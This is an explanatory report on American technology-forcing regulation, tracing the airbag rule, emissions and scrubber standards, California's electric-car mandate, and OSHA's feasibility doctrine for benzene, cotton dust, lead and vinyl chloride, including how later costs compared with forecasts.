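| 1972 | NHTSA moves full protection in front seats to August 1975 and allows ignition interlocks until then | Car makers wanted a cheaper alternative |
| 1972 | A federal appeals court strikes down most of the rule | The crash test was not objective enough |
| 1974 | Congress bans interlock requirements and gives itself a veto over similar rules | Drivers hated the interlocks |
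| 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspends the requirement | He expected the public to resist |
| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, restores it for model years 1982 to 1984 | He saw no need for the large trial that Coleman wanted |
| 1981 | NHTSA delays the rule, then rescinds it | The industry was in financial trouble, and most of the belts it planned to fit were detachable |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rejects the rescission | NHTSA had not considered simply requiring airbags |
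| 1984 | Secretary Elizabeth Dole phases the rule in over model years 1987 to 1990 | Car makers could still choose automatic belts |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags in every new car from September 1997 | Buyers had come to want them |

An ignition interlock stops a car from starting until the occupants buckle up. Ford proposed it as a substitute for airbags. Safety advocates thought it might save ten thousand lives a year, but so many drivers complained to Congress that the interlock disappeared after one model year.

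The industry had airbags well before any of this ended. General Motors put them in 1,000 Chevrolets in 1973 and ordered sensors for 100,000 more cars. It sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, then stopped offering them. In 1976 Coleman found passive restraints technologically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement.

Abeles (2004), in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, found that the cost of airbags fell dramatically once car makers produced them in volume. The industry had tended to overestimate the cost, sometimes deliberately, by assuming small production runs, while government agencies and safety groups had often underestimated it. NHTSA's forecasts of the benefits were too high, or at least premature. In 1977 it expected passive restraints to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 2003, when just over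 half of the vehicles on the road had two airbags, it estimated that airbags had saved 12,776 people in total.

### Why converters arrived and airbags didn't

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compared the two rules and attributed the difference to politics and to how the agencies carried out the rules, not to complexity or cost. Credibility is a central part of their argument, according to Lee and colleagues' summary of an earlier version. NHTSA could postpone its own standard, so the car makers had good reason to fight it, whereas the EPA needed an act of Congress to postpone its standard.

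The EPA itself granted three suspensions, but the suspensions left the final limits in place, and only Congress could change those limits. A transportation secretary, by contrast, could suspend the airbag rule indefinitely.

Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a black box. They argue that a company may introduce a device before solving its technical problems, particularly when car makers and suppliers must develop it together. The objection has some merit, because the airbags of 1974 were not a finished product. General Motors and Ford dropped airbags partly because of doubts about the safety of people sitting out of position, and in 1998 Congress had to order designs that were less dangerous to infants and children.

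But the catalytic converters of 1973 weren't finished either, and Lee and colleagues' own data make it hard to blame a shortage of invention. They found 6,357 car-safety patents between 1968 and 1998, which rose and fell much as the emission patents did. Airbag patents increased with the cost of complying with safety rules. The dates also support Gerard and Lave's account. The officials who stopped the rule in 1976 and 1981 cited public resistance, the industry's finances and the car makers' choice of belts, and didn't say that airbags failed to work.

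The courts widened the gap between the agencies. NHTSA lost six of the ten cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978, according to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*. Judges accepted in principle that the agency could force new technology, but they wanted real-world evidence that the technology was practicable, which nobody could supply for equipment not yet in use. The EPA also lost in *International Harvester*, where the court wanted better proof. NHTSA could lose a rule when it lost in court, but Congress itself had set the EPA's emission limits, so the EPA's defeat only delayed them by a year.

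NHTSA adapted by giving up on technology-forcing. For years it wrote few new rules and concentrated on recalling defective cars. When it returned to rulemaking, it mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing, such as electronic stability control. Mashaw and Harfst note that this approach kept the agency out of court, and that deferring to the industry's timetable, as in the airbag case, may have led to avoidable deaths.

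Regulation and buyer demand both helped airbags eventually spread. Chrysler made them standard in its domestic cars in 1988, and American manufacturers went from about 400,000 airbag-equipped cars in 1989 to nearly two million in 1990. The 1984 rule put pressure on manufacturers, but they could have met it with automatic belts, as most Japanese companies did at first. Buyers disliked those belts and had begun to care about safety. Abeles thinks demand for safety sold airbags, and airbags in turn made buyers think about safety.

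### Scrubbers and a mixed standard

Coal-fired power plants release sulphur dioxide, which a scrubber can remove from the flue gas, usually with wet lime or limestone. In 1971 the EPA limited sulphur dioxide from new plants, which could comply by installing scrubbers or burning low-sulphur coal. In 1977 Congress largely ruled out relying on low-sulphur coal alone by requiring plants to remove a percentage of the pollution whatever coal they burned. The EPA set that percentage at 90 in 1979, or as low as 70 for plants whose emissions were already low.

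The statute behind this rule doesn't fit either model exactly. It called for the best system that had been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account, which sounds like a best-available-technology rule. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), utilities attacked the 90 percent requirement as unproven, and environmentalists attacked the 70 percent option as lax. The D.C. Circuit upheld both standards. It let the EPA demand better design and operation of an established technology than existing plants had achieved, as long as substantial evidence showed that the improvements were feasible. It accepted the lower figure partly because the EPA wanted to leave room for dry scrubbing, a newer and potentially cheaper method that couldn't yet meet a 90 percent limit and might not have survived a uniform one.

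Lee and colleagues count scrubbers among the successes of technology forcing, citing research that found they became more effective and less costly. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003), by the economist David Popp, however, found that patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run, with little sign that they removed more pollution. A plant required to remove 90 percent gains nothing from removing 95, but removal improved with the patents of the 1990s, when plants could trade emission permits and each extra ton removed was worth money.

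### California's electric cars

In 1990 California's Air Resources Board ordered the largest car makers to sell zero-emission vehicles, which in practice meant battery-electric cars. These were to make up 2 percent of their sales in the state in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. In this case the technology itself was the obstacle, because batteries were heavy and expensive and ran down quickly. In 1996 the board dropped the requirements for the years before 2003, and it later rewrote the 10 percent rule so that hybrids and very clean petrol cars could satisfy much of it.

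Even so, Lee and colleagues credit the mandate with hastening both electric cars and hybrids. Electric and plug-in hybrid cars passed 10 percent of new sales in California around 2021 and reached about a quarter in 2024. It is hard to say how much of this growth the mandate caused, because by then lithium batteries, first developed for portable electronics, had become far cheaper, and buyers had received years of subsidies. The mandate did help Tesla, an important newcomer, which earned money by selling its surplus credits to companies that had built too few electric cars.

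In 2022 the board set a much more ambitious target of 35 percent for 2026 models, rising to 100 percent in 2035. This target was blocked for political reasons. California needs a waiver from the EPA to run its own car standards, and the EPA granted one for the new rule in December 2024. In June 2025 President Trump signed a resolution of Congress that cancelled the waiver. Congress had used a procedure for overturning recent federal rules by simple majority, although its own auditors had advised that a waiver was not a rule. California and ten other states sued.

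Next, in February 2026, the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and repealed the vehicle greenhouse-gas standards that depended on it. Opponents challenged this in court too.

The 1970 limits lasted partly because Congress had written them into law, but the waiver shows that Congress can also remove a standard. A target set thirteen years ahead has to survive three presidential elections. Companies know this, and those that invest early lose the most if the rule disappears, much as the D.C. Circuit feared for Ford in 1973.

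### Passing the test

Volkswagen evaded its emissions limit by cheating on the official test. By the late 2000s, the American nitrogen oxide limit for its diesel cars was 0.07 grams per mile, less than a fifth of the target that Congress had abandoned in 1977. The company wrote software that recognised the pattern of an official laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the software turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust in ordinary driving, and Volkswagen admitted the deception the following year.

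Volkswagen broke the law, but manufacturers could have exploited the same weakness in the airbag rule legally. By 1981 they planned to meet the rule with automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and most owners could have detached those belts permanently. Many people would then have had no protection in cars that had passed the crash test.

### The conditions for success

These few American cases differed in several ways at once, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one condition. Some patterns are still fairly clear.

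Strict standards can promote innovation when a solution is within reach. In *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985) call strictness the most important influence on innovation. Under a mild limit, firms tend to make small adjustments to existing equipment, as car makers did before 1970. A solution was within reach for the catalytic converter, which already worked when new and had to be made to last, but the electric-car battery of 1990 needed a different chemistry and a much larger market. Ashford and colleagues advise regulators to consider an industry's record of innovation as well as its present equipment, and to look beyond the regulated firms to suppliers and makers of substitutes. In the 1970s that would have meant asking the catalyst companies, which had less reason than the car makers to call a strict rule impossible because they stood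 to profit from it.

Firms must also expect the requirement to last. They often start work before a rule exists if they believe one is coming. Ashford and colleagues cite PCBs, toxic industrial chemicals for which manufacturers began seeking substitutes years before formal regulation. They caution, however, that too much certainty about how strict the final standard will be encourages firms to do the minimum. The car standards came close to a workable balance, because firms were unsure of the dates but sure of two of the three limits. With airbags, the requirement itself was in doubt for two decades.

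Regulators have to measure the result they want, under the conditions in which people will use the product. Otherwise the cheapest way to comply may be to pass the test without achieving that result.

Technology-forcing also works more easily when the public hardly notices the new technology. Drivers with a catalytic converter had to buy unleaded petrol but otherwise didn't have to think about it. The ignition interlock interfered with every trip, and Congress ended the requirement within a year. Owners have to adjust more to an electric car than to a converter, and electric cars also threaten established businesses, so a mandate for them needs political support that lasts for its whole timetable.

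## How does OSHA decide what is feasible?

In December 1970, Congress ordered car makers to cut emissions by 90 percent and also passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act. The Act contained no exposure limits and left them to the Secretary of Labor, who acts through OSHA. Section 6(b)(5), reprinted in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, covers toxic materials and harmful physical agents. It requires the secretary to set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health or functional capacity", even if the employee is exposed to the hazard regularly for a whole working life. The secretary must act on "the best available evidence".

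OSHA must first find that workers face a significant risk, and then choose the most protective limit that industry can meet technically and afford. Between 1980 and 1991, the courts worked out what each step involves in disputes over benzene, cotton dust and lead.

### Where the word came from

An early House version of the section had no feasibility limit and required the secretary to make sure that no employee suffered any impairment of health. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1981 cotton dust decision, Senator Jacob Javits added the idea of feasibility because the House text might have required absolute safety. Senator Peter Dominick still feared that the sentence, read literally, could "close every business in this nation". He tried to delete it, failed, and then helped write a compromise. The final text covers only toxic materials and harmful physical agents, protects only against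 "material" impairment, and keeps the words "to the extent feasible".

### Finding a significant risk

Benzene, an ingredient of fuels and solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 OSHA cut the exposure limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. The agency had little evidence of harm at 10, but its policy for any carcinogen was to presume that no exposure was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit at the lowest feasible level.

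In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the new limit. No opinion won a majority, and the leading one, by Justice John Paul Stevens, relied on a different section of the act, which defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that a new standard is necessary only if the workplace is unsafe, and that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe. OSHA therefore has to show that existing exposures more likely than not pose a significant risk before it considers what is feasible.

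Stevens gave two examples to illustrate when a risk might be significant. If a glass of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk would clearly be insignificant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well want to act. He left OSHA to decide where between those odds a risk becomes significant.

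He worried that without this step, feasibility would be the only limit on OSHA, and the agency could regulate each of the thousands of known or suspected carcinogens used in industry at enormous cost and for little benefit. The benzene rule would have cost oil refiners about $82,000 per worker to protect 300 people, few of whom may have been in much danger.

OSHA objected that it would have to wait for workers to die before it could regulate. Stevens answered that OSHA did not need scientific certainty or an exact probability. It could also order monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below the limit, and tighten the limit later if the results were bad. OSHA already had a usable estimate from industry witnesses, who said existing exposures would cause at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years, or about one death per 2,000 workers over a 45-year career. That is not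 far from Stevens's example of a risk worth acting on. But OSHA had rejected the estimate, arguing that nobody could calculate the risk at such low exposures.

### No weighing of costs against benefits

In the benzene case, the Supreme Court did not decide whether OSHA must also compare a rule's costs with its benefits. It decided that question a year later, in the cotton dust case.

Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, and at least 35,000 current and former mill workers had its most disabling form. In 1978 OSHA set limits of 200 micrograms per cubic metre for making yarn, 750 for weaving and 500 for most other work. The industry wanted 500 for yarn as well. OSHA expected a quarter of yarn workers to develop at least a mild form of the disease at that level, and about 13 percent at 200. The textile union asked for 100, but OSHA refused because the industry did not have the technology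 to meet that limit. OSHA set the weaving limit much higher partly because dust controls in weaving might not be feasible even with massive spending.

The mill owners argued that the costs had to bear a reasonable relationship to the benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to three. Justice William Brennan used the dictionary definition of "feasible", which is "capable of being done". He wrote that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable. When Congress wants an agency to weigh costs against benefits, it says so in the statute, as it did in the Flood Control Act of 1936.

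Brennan also explained why OSHA could not apply both tests. If cost-benefit analysis led to a limit of 1,000 micrograms and feasibility analysis led to 500, OSHA would have to choose 1,000 to satisfy both, and the words "to the extent feasible" would have no effect.

Cost still matters, but only when it threatens the industry's survival. OSHA estimated that the cotton dust rule would cost $656.5 million, and the Court left in place a lower court's conclusion that the industry could bear it. The litigation over lead settled two questions that the dictionary definition of "feasible" leaves open: how much financial damage makes a limit unachievable, and how sure OSHA must be that a new machine will work.

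### How OSHA arrived at 50 micrograms of lead

In the late 1970s, at least 800,000 Americans in more than 40 industries breathed lead at work. OSHA had adopted an existing limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre in 1971 without its own rulemaking. In October 1975 it proposed lowering the limit to 100, and its final rule in November 1978 set it at 50.

To set the number, OSHA started with the goal of keeping lead in workers' blood at or below 40 micrograms per 100 grams. The industry thought levels up to 80 were acceptable, since workers below that seldom felt ill. OSHA relied on evidence that damage begins long before symptoms do. Richard Wedeen, a kidney researcher, had found kidney disease in 19 of the 51 lead workers he examined, and only one of the 19 had a blood level above 80. Even 40 was a compromise, because lead starts to interfere with the making of red blood cells at levels as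 low as 10 and may harm reproduction below 30. OSHA accepted that it could not feasibly prevent every such effect.

OSHA's consultants turned a blood level into an air limit using a model of how lead moves between the blood and the bones, liver, kidneys and soft tissue, where it builds up over the years. They predicted that with 50 micrograms in the air, the great majority of a plant's workers would have blood levels of 40 or less once newer employees had replaced those who had stored lead for decades.

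The limit of 50 was therefore partly a harm-based level. OSHA used the feasibility analysis to decide whether each industry could reach it, and by when. Every employer had to bring exposures down to 50 immediately, by any mix of methods, including respirators. Each industry then had between one and ten years to reach 50 using only engineering controls, such as enclosures and ventilation, and changes in how people worked. Primary smelters, which extract lead from ore, and secondary smelters, which recycle scrap, both had three years to reach 100, but primary smelters had ten years to reach 50 and secondary smelters had five.

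### The two tests

Both companies and unions sued, and the unions argued that the rule was too weak. In *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (D.C. Cir. 1980), Judge J. Skelly Wright upheld the limit of 50 and set out the tests OSHA has to pass when someone challenges a new standard.

To show that a limit is technologically feasible, OSHA must prove "a reasonable possibility that the typical firm" can develop and install controls that meet the limit in most of its operations. It can point to equipment already in use, or to equipment that "has been conceived and is reasonably capable of experimental refinement" and of spreading through the industry before the deadline. It doesn't have to name the specific device that will meet the limit.

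To establish that a standard is economically feasible, OSHA must make a reasonable estimate of its costs and show that they probably won't "threaten the existence or competitive structure of an industry". A standard can pass this test even if some firms close. An employer who has lagged behind the rest of the industry in protecting workers, and who can't afford to catch up, has no right to a weaker rule. The D.C. Circuit accepted that as many as 200 small battery makers might close, because at least 30 larger ones, with 90 percent of the market, would keep competing.

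Wright also required OSHA to show that the new technology would cut exposures significantly even if it fell short of the limit, so that companies would not spend heavily for nothing.

The word "conceived" makes this doctrine partly technology-forcing. Wright wrote that OSHA can go beyond the best existing plant, to levels "never attained anywhere". The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, had already let OSHA do so in the vinyl chloride rule. But OSHA has to describe a plausible route to meeting its limit. Congress did not have to do that in 1970, when it set a nitrogen oxide target that the car industry then failed to reach.

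### How the smelters passed

The primary lead smelters show that OSHA could find a limit feasible with only a rough plan for meeting it. Four companies ran seven of these plants. One early stage is sintering, which heats the ore to drive off sulphur. The air at the cleanest sintering operation in the country contained 1,000 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, twenty times the new limit of 50, and the air at the worst contained 14,000. OSHA's own consultants did not think that sintering could get down to even 100.

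OSHA relied instead on two other witnesses. Melvin First of the Harvard School of Public Health testified that a properly enclosed machine releases no dust, so processes "are controlled or they are not controlled". Most smelters had never tried basic measures such as vacuum sweeping and exhaust ventilation, because they had relied on respirators. Frank Block of the Bureau of Mines described a wet chemical process that would eliminate sintering. It existed only in a laboratory, but OSHA had evidence that a pilot plant could follow in three or four years and that the industry could adopt the process within ten.

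The D.C. Circuit accepted this and called the ten-year deadline perhaps the most important single reason for finding the standard feasible. It reasoned that if existing techniques could get a furnace down to 100, ten more years of development could get it to 50.

OSHA's case that secondary smelters could comply was firmer. It rested mainly on a mechanised system that the Danish manufacturer Svend Bergsoe had already built, which had brought the lead level in one plant's air well below 100. Most American smelters would have had to rebuild to use it. The industry pointed out that Bergsoe wanted to sell his system, but did not dispute his results. Bergsoe's evidence served his commercial interest, so it deserved more suspicion than the converter suppliers' warnings to the EPA in 1973, which went against theirs.

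OSHA's economic evidence was thinner. It estimated that reducing exposures to 100 would cost the primary smelters 0.4 to 0.6 cents per pound of lead, and that they could raise their prices by a cent without losing their customers. It never estimated the cost of going from 100 to 50, because nobody knew what equipment that would take. In effect it assumed that the remaining 0.4 to 0.6 cents would cover that cost, or that the companies could pay the rest out of profits, and the court accepted this.

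### Respirators and the plea of infeasibility

In 1973 the same court had refused to accept the EPA's prediction that car makers could meet the 1975 limits, but seven years later it accepted OSHA's prediction about a process that nobody had tried outside a laboratory. The most likely explanation is that a wrong prediction would do less damage in OSHA's case. A smelter that missed the lead limit could hand out respirators and stay open, while a car maker that missed the 1975 limits could not legally sell its cars.

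Wright said as much. The chance to reopen the question later, and the assurance that employers could fall back on respirators, would "greatly ease OSHA's preliminary burden". An employer in difficulty had several ways to get relief:

- It could ask for a temporary variance if it lacked the staff, equipment or building time to comply by the deadline. A variance lasts a year at most, and OSHA can renew it twice. The employer must protect its workers in the meantime and have a programme for complying.
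- It could wait until OSHA cited it for a violation, and then prove that the controls were infeasible in a particular operation.
- It could also argue at that stage that the standard had turned out to be infeasible for the whole industry.
- It could petition OSHA to write a new rule.

The lead industry argued that once the deadlines passed, only a temporary variance could excuse an employer, and that variances were too brief to help much. Earlier standards had required only "feasible" controls, but OSHA dropped that word from the lead standard. Any employer who failed to reduce airborne lead to 50 micrograms per cubic meter without relying on respirators would be in violation. OSHA's lawyers assured the court that the agency would never enforce an impossible standard. They cited the Clean Air Act, under which the EPA or Congress had always stepped in when industry could not comply.

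Wright also explained how a standard could ever be infeasible if employers need only do what is feasible. His answer was that the burden of proof shifts once the standard takes effect. Before then, OSHA must prove that the industry in general can meet it. Afterward, the law presumes that each employer can, and an employer who says otherwise has to prove it.

An employer who proves that the limit is infeasible at its plant must still install controls that reduce exposure as far as they can, and then supply respirators to make up the difference. Its workers are still supposed to breathe no more than 50 micrograms, but this now depends on masks that fit properly and stay on for the whole shift. Under the four questions for classifying a rule, failure lowers the requirement for the plant and leaves the remaining burden on the worker.

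### The remand

OSHA had studied the biggest lead industries in some detail. It had put about 40 others in a single category and declared the limit feasible for all of them, reasoning that their exposures were low and the controls simple. The court rejected that approach, found the evidence good enough for ten industries, and sent the question of feasibility in the other 38 back to OSHA. Until OSHA resolved it, those 38 industries had to meet the limit of 50 with the help of respirators.

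The work took OSHA until the 1990s. In 1981 it found a limit of 50 feasible for all but nine of the industries, and in 1989 for eight of those nine. The exception was foundries that cast metals other than iron. The limit was technically feasible for them, but OSHA calculated that meeting it would close between 42 and 57 percent of the foundries with fewer than 20 employees. These small foundries made up 60 percent of the industry. So in 1990 OSHA set a limit of 75 for small foundries and kept the larger ones at 50. Even at 75, it expected about 138 of the 736 small foundries to close. It considered that acceptable because they had only about 4 percent of the industry's capacity.

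Six industries challenged the new findings. The D.C. Circuit (1991) upheld all but one.

Several of the challenges concerned how to measure what a plant already achieves. OSHA usually relied on the geometric mean of its air samples:

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean gives extreme readings much less weight than an ordinary average does. At one lead chemicals plant, OSHA had 31 samples for maintenance workers, and 60 percent of them were below 50. The samples had an ordinary average of 152 and a geometric mean of 22. The court attributed the gap to a single reading of 1,715, the kind a spill or monitoring fault can produce, and agreed that the geometric mean better reflected routine conditions.

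But that one reading explains only part of the gap. Without it, the ordinary average of the other 30 samples would still be about 100, twice the limit. Because lead builds up in the body, the ordinary average is the better guide to how much a worker takes in. The geometric mean is a poor way to judge whether workers are safe, though it is a reasonable way to judge whether a plant's controls work on most days, which is roughly the legal test.

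The foundries complained that OSHA had drawn its evidence from two state-of-the-art plants, one of which, according to its owner, was built specially to meet the limit. The court replied that OSHA can base a standard for everyone on the most advanced plants, provided that typical firms could install and afford similar controls. OSHA concluded that conventional controls, already in use somewhere in each of these industries, would be enough, so it did not need to force any new technology.

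OSHA lost in court over the makers of brass and bronze ingots, an industry of sixteen producers. It estimated that compliance would cost them $2.9 million a year, which they could not pass on to customers. Accounts for eleven of them showed losses in every year from 1983 to 1985 and a nominal profit in 1986. OSHA discounted these figures because they were combined and left out the other five firms. It then relied on figures for a wider group of 60 metal companies, of which ingot makers could have been at most 27 percent, and concluded that compliance would take about a third of the industry's profits. The court found that the substitute data had the same faults as the data OSHA had rejected, and worse ones. OSHA had also used the new figures without letting the ingot makers comment on them.

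OSHA lost on the evidence, and the test did not change. Seventeen years after issuing the lead standard, OSHA found in *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1995) that the ingot makers could afford to reach 75 within six years.

### The position in 2026

Section 6(b)(5) still has the wording that the Supreme Court interpreted in 1981, and OSHA must still find a significant risk and then apply the two feasibility tests. OSHA's *Lead*, the current federal rule for general industry, still sets the limit at 50 micrograms per cubic meter, though small foundries and ingot makers need only reach 75 through engineering and work practices. The rule now makes explicit what Wright had to infer: an employer who can show that full controls are not feasible must reduce exposures to the "lowest feasible level" and use respirators for the rest. For jobs that exceed the limit on 30 days a year or fewer, engineering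 controls need only bring exposure down to 200.

The act says that the secretary "may" revise a standard, and sets no timetable. In 2022 OSHA asked for comments on lowering the blood lead level at which employers must move a worker away from exposure, but it dropped the project in September 2025, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). A separate OSHA (2025) proposal would allow employers to use different types of respirators under the lead standards but would not change the limit. In July 2026 AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, reported that OSHA planned to hold hearings on its respirator proposals that August.

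California has gone much further. On January 1, 2025, it cut its limit from 50 to 10 in both construction and general industry, according to AIHA's *Cal/OSHA Clarifies Requirements on Lead Exposure during Abrasive Blasting* (2025). California employers must now begin extra precautions at 2, compared with the federal figure of 30, according to the state regulator's guidance, Cal/OSHA's *Occupational Lead Exposure Prevention*. Cal/OSHA made an allowance for one difficult job, abrasive blasting, which strips old paint with a jet of grit. It set a temporary limit of 25 for that work and will tighten the rules in 2030.

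## What did feasibility-limited rules achieve, and what did they leave undone?

OSHA's exposure limits mostly worked where companies complied with them, and compliance usually cost less than OSHA had forecast. Few of the closures that industries predicted happened. But OSHA issued new limits slowly, and it set some at levels it knew would leave workers in danger, because it had not found a way to go lower.

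### What OSHA forecast and what industries did

In 1992 two congressional committees asked how closely OSHA's forecasts matched later events. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that served Congress, answered in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995). It followed up on eight rules, five on toxic substances and three on accident hazards. For some of the broadest rules, it studied a single industry, such as one where compliance looked difficult.

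| Rule and industry studied | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride (1974), chemical plants | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Compliance was much easier than expected |
| Cotton dust (1978), textile mills | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills replaced their old machines |
| Lead (1978), secondary smelters | $150 million in equipment | At most $20 million by 1994 | Most smelters did not install the controls |
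| Ethylene oxide (1984), hospitals | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more | Many hospitals went well below the limit |
| Formaldehyde (1987), metal foundries | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year | Foundries switched to cleaner resins |
| Grain dust (1987), grain elevators and mills | $41–69 million a year | Unknown | Too little data |
| Power presses (1988), manufacturers | $49–77 million a year, against savings of $182 million | Almost nothing spent or saved | Hardly any firm adopted the new device |
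| Maintenance platforms (1989), high-rise buildings | A net saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a loss of $0.4 million | Developers built fewer towers |

OSHA had judged technological feasibility correctly in seven of the eight cases and economic feasibility in six. The lead rule was doubtful on both counts. The other economic misjudgment, over power presses, was unusual because OSHA was relaxing an older rule. The new rule let manufacturers trigger a press with an electronic sensor instead of a hand switch if an independent body certified the equipment. No independent body thought certification was worth the risk of lawsuits, so manufacturers hardly used the sensors.

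Eight rules are a small sample, and the office favoured difficult and controversial cases when choosing most of them, which makes the good results more convincing. But it took its accounts of vinyl chloride and cotton dust from published studies of rules that were already famous. Wider reviews have found similar results. *Technology-Based?* (Colburn, 2017) cites research showing that regulators overestimate costs much more often than they underestimate them, mainly because forecasters leave out new technology.

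OSHA had a legal reason to leave it out. The agency must prove feasibility with evidence that will survive a lawsuit, and the safest evidence is equipment that somebody already uses. So its forecasts focused on fans, enclosures and better housekeeping, which companies could add to their existing operations. In the foundry case, OSHA listed resins that gave off less formaldehyde as an option but based its estimate on ventilation and enclosure. Most foundries bought the resins.

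Overestimating a rule's cost does no harm if the industry can afford the rule anyway, but it matters when the agency settles for a weak limit because it thinks nothing stricter is possible. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that this happened in at least one of the eight cases, and perhaps two.

### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is the gas used to make PVC, the plastic in pipes, flooring and records. In 1974 about 1,500 Americans worked in plants that made the gas and about 5,000 in plants that turned it into PVC. Workers in the PVC plants were exposed to more of the gas, because the equipment was indoors and some of them had to clean the insides of the reactors by hand.

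In 1961 Dow Chemical, one of the largest producers of vinyl chloride, recommended a limit of 50 parts per million of air (ppm) after finding liver damage in animals at 100 ppm, but the industry kept its own limit of 500 ppm. In January 1973 companies learned that European researchers had produced tumours in rats at 250 ppm. The government's workplace health institute, NIOSH, did not hear of it until July. *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit's decision on the rule that followed, calls the industry's conduct "a course of continued procrastination".

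In January 1974 B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer that only 20 to 30 Americans get each year. More reports followed, and the court eventually counted 13 deaths. In April OSHA cut the limit to 50 ppm by emergency order. Four days later a laboratory working for the chemical industry's trade association reported that mice had developed the same cancer at that level.

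In May OSHA proposed that workers should breathe no detectable vinyl chloride. In October it settled on 1 ppm averaged over an eight-hour day, with peaks of up to 5 ppm for no more than 15 minutes. None of the experts could name a safe level, so OSHA chose roughly the lowest level that instruments could measure, then considered whether it was feasible.

Companies predicted that a strict limit on vinyl chloride would ruin the industry. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, an advocacy group's collection of such warnings, includes the Society of the Plastics Industry's statement that none of its members could operate under the limit NIOSH wanted. The Cry Wolf Project also quotes the chemical manufacturers' association, which said that any limit below 50 ppm was "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". A representative of Hooker Chemical predicted the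 loss of at least 50,000 jobs. A figure of 2.2 million jobs also circulated. Time magazine traced it to a consultancy's study of all the jobs that depended on PVC, so the country would lose that many only if production stopped altogether.

OSHA's own consultant largely agreed with the companies. It thought plants making the gas could get down to 2 to 5 ppm, but PVC plants only to 10 to 15 ppm. Reaching 2 to 5 ppm would raise the price of vinyl chloride about 4 percent, from 7.41 cents a pound to 7.69. Eliminating all detectable gas would instead raise it 72 percent, to 12.71 cents.

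OSHA answered that no company had yet installed all the available controls, so every estimate of the lowest achievable level, including its own consultant's, was guesswork. It conceded that plants would not reach 1 ppm in every job. The rule therefore required employers to get as close to 1 ppm as feasible with engineering controls and better work practices, and to supply respirators where exposure remained above that level.

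The industry sued. In one brief, preserved in the ToxicDocs archive, it argued that employees would have to wear respirators full time and that nobody could run a plant safely that way. In January 1975 the Second Circuit rejected all of the companies' claims, in an opinion by Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice. The court accepted that OSHA, with enough evidence, could require controls that nobody in the industry had yet used. ELR's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, a law reporter's note on the case, remarks that the judges dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply.

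The industry complied within about 18 months, at roughly a quarter of the cost that OSHA's consultant had forecast. Production capacity fell only modestly, and the companies had little trouble supplying their customers. They mostly complied in the ways OSHA had expected, by sealing leaks, improving ventilation, redesigning reactors and automating manual work. The industry also developed a "stripping" process that nobody had forecast, which made PVC more efficiently and exposed workers to less gas. It was on the market within a year of the rule, and its developers earned money by licensing it.

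Compliance may have been less complete than this account suggests. A survey for NIOSH found laboratory technicians, operators and loaders breathing more than 1 ppm at two of the three vinyl chloride plants it covered, though its measurements may date from before the plants had finished adjusting.

The controls were probably cheap in part because sealing leaks left companies with more vinyl chloride to sell. A press clipping from the period in the ToxicDocs archive reports an industry spokesman's estimate that the industry lost 5 percent of its output to leaks.

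The vinyl chloride standard is the best-known success of a feasibility statute, and OSHA set it against most of the evidence it had about feasibility. If OSHA had followed its consultant, the limit for PVC workers would have been ten to fifteen times as high. OSHA could take that risk, as it later did with lead, because employers could use respirators if they couldn't meet the limit otherwise.

### Cotton dust and lead

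The textile mills also met their new limits, and the Office of Technology Assessment reports that crippling lung disease fell from 20 percent of the workforce to about 1 percent. OSHA had expected the mills to fit fans and covers to their old machines, but many bought new machines because of pressure from foreign competitors. The new machines ran faster, needed fewer workers and released less dust. Equipment suppliers had warned of bottlenecks, and OSHA had worried that small mills would struggle to raise the money, but neither problem was serious.

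The rule was only partly responsible, since competition would have pushed many mills to modernise anyway. The fall in disease is also hard to compare with OSHA's forecast of 13 percent, because the forecast covered only yarn workers and included mild cases.

Researchers who checked in the early 1980s found no new controls that would have made the textile union's proposed limit of 100 micrograms for yarn-making widely achievable. This supports OSHA's decision to reject that limit, but only partly, because once 200 micrograms was legal, nobody had much reason to develop controls that could reach 100.

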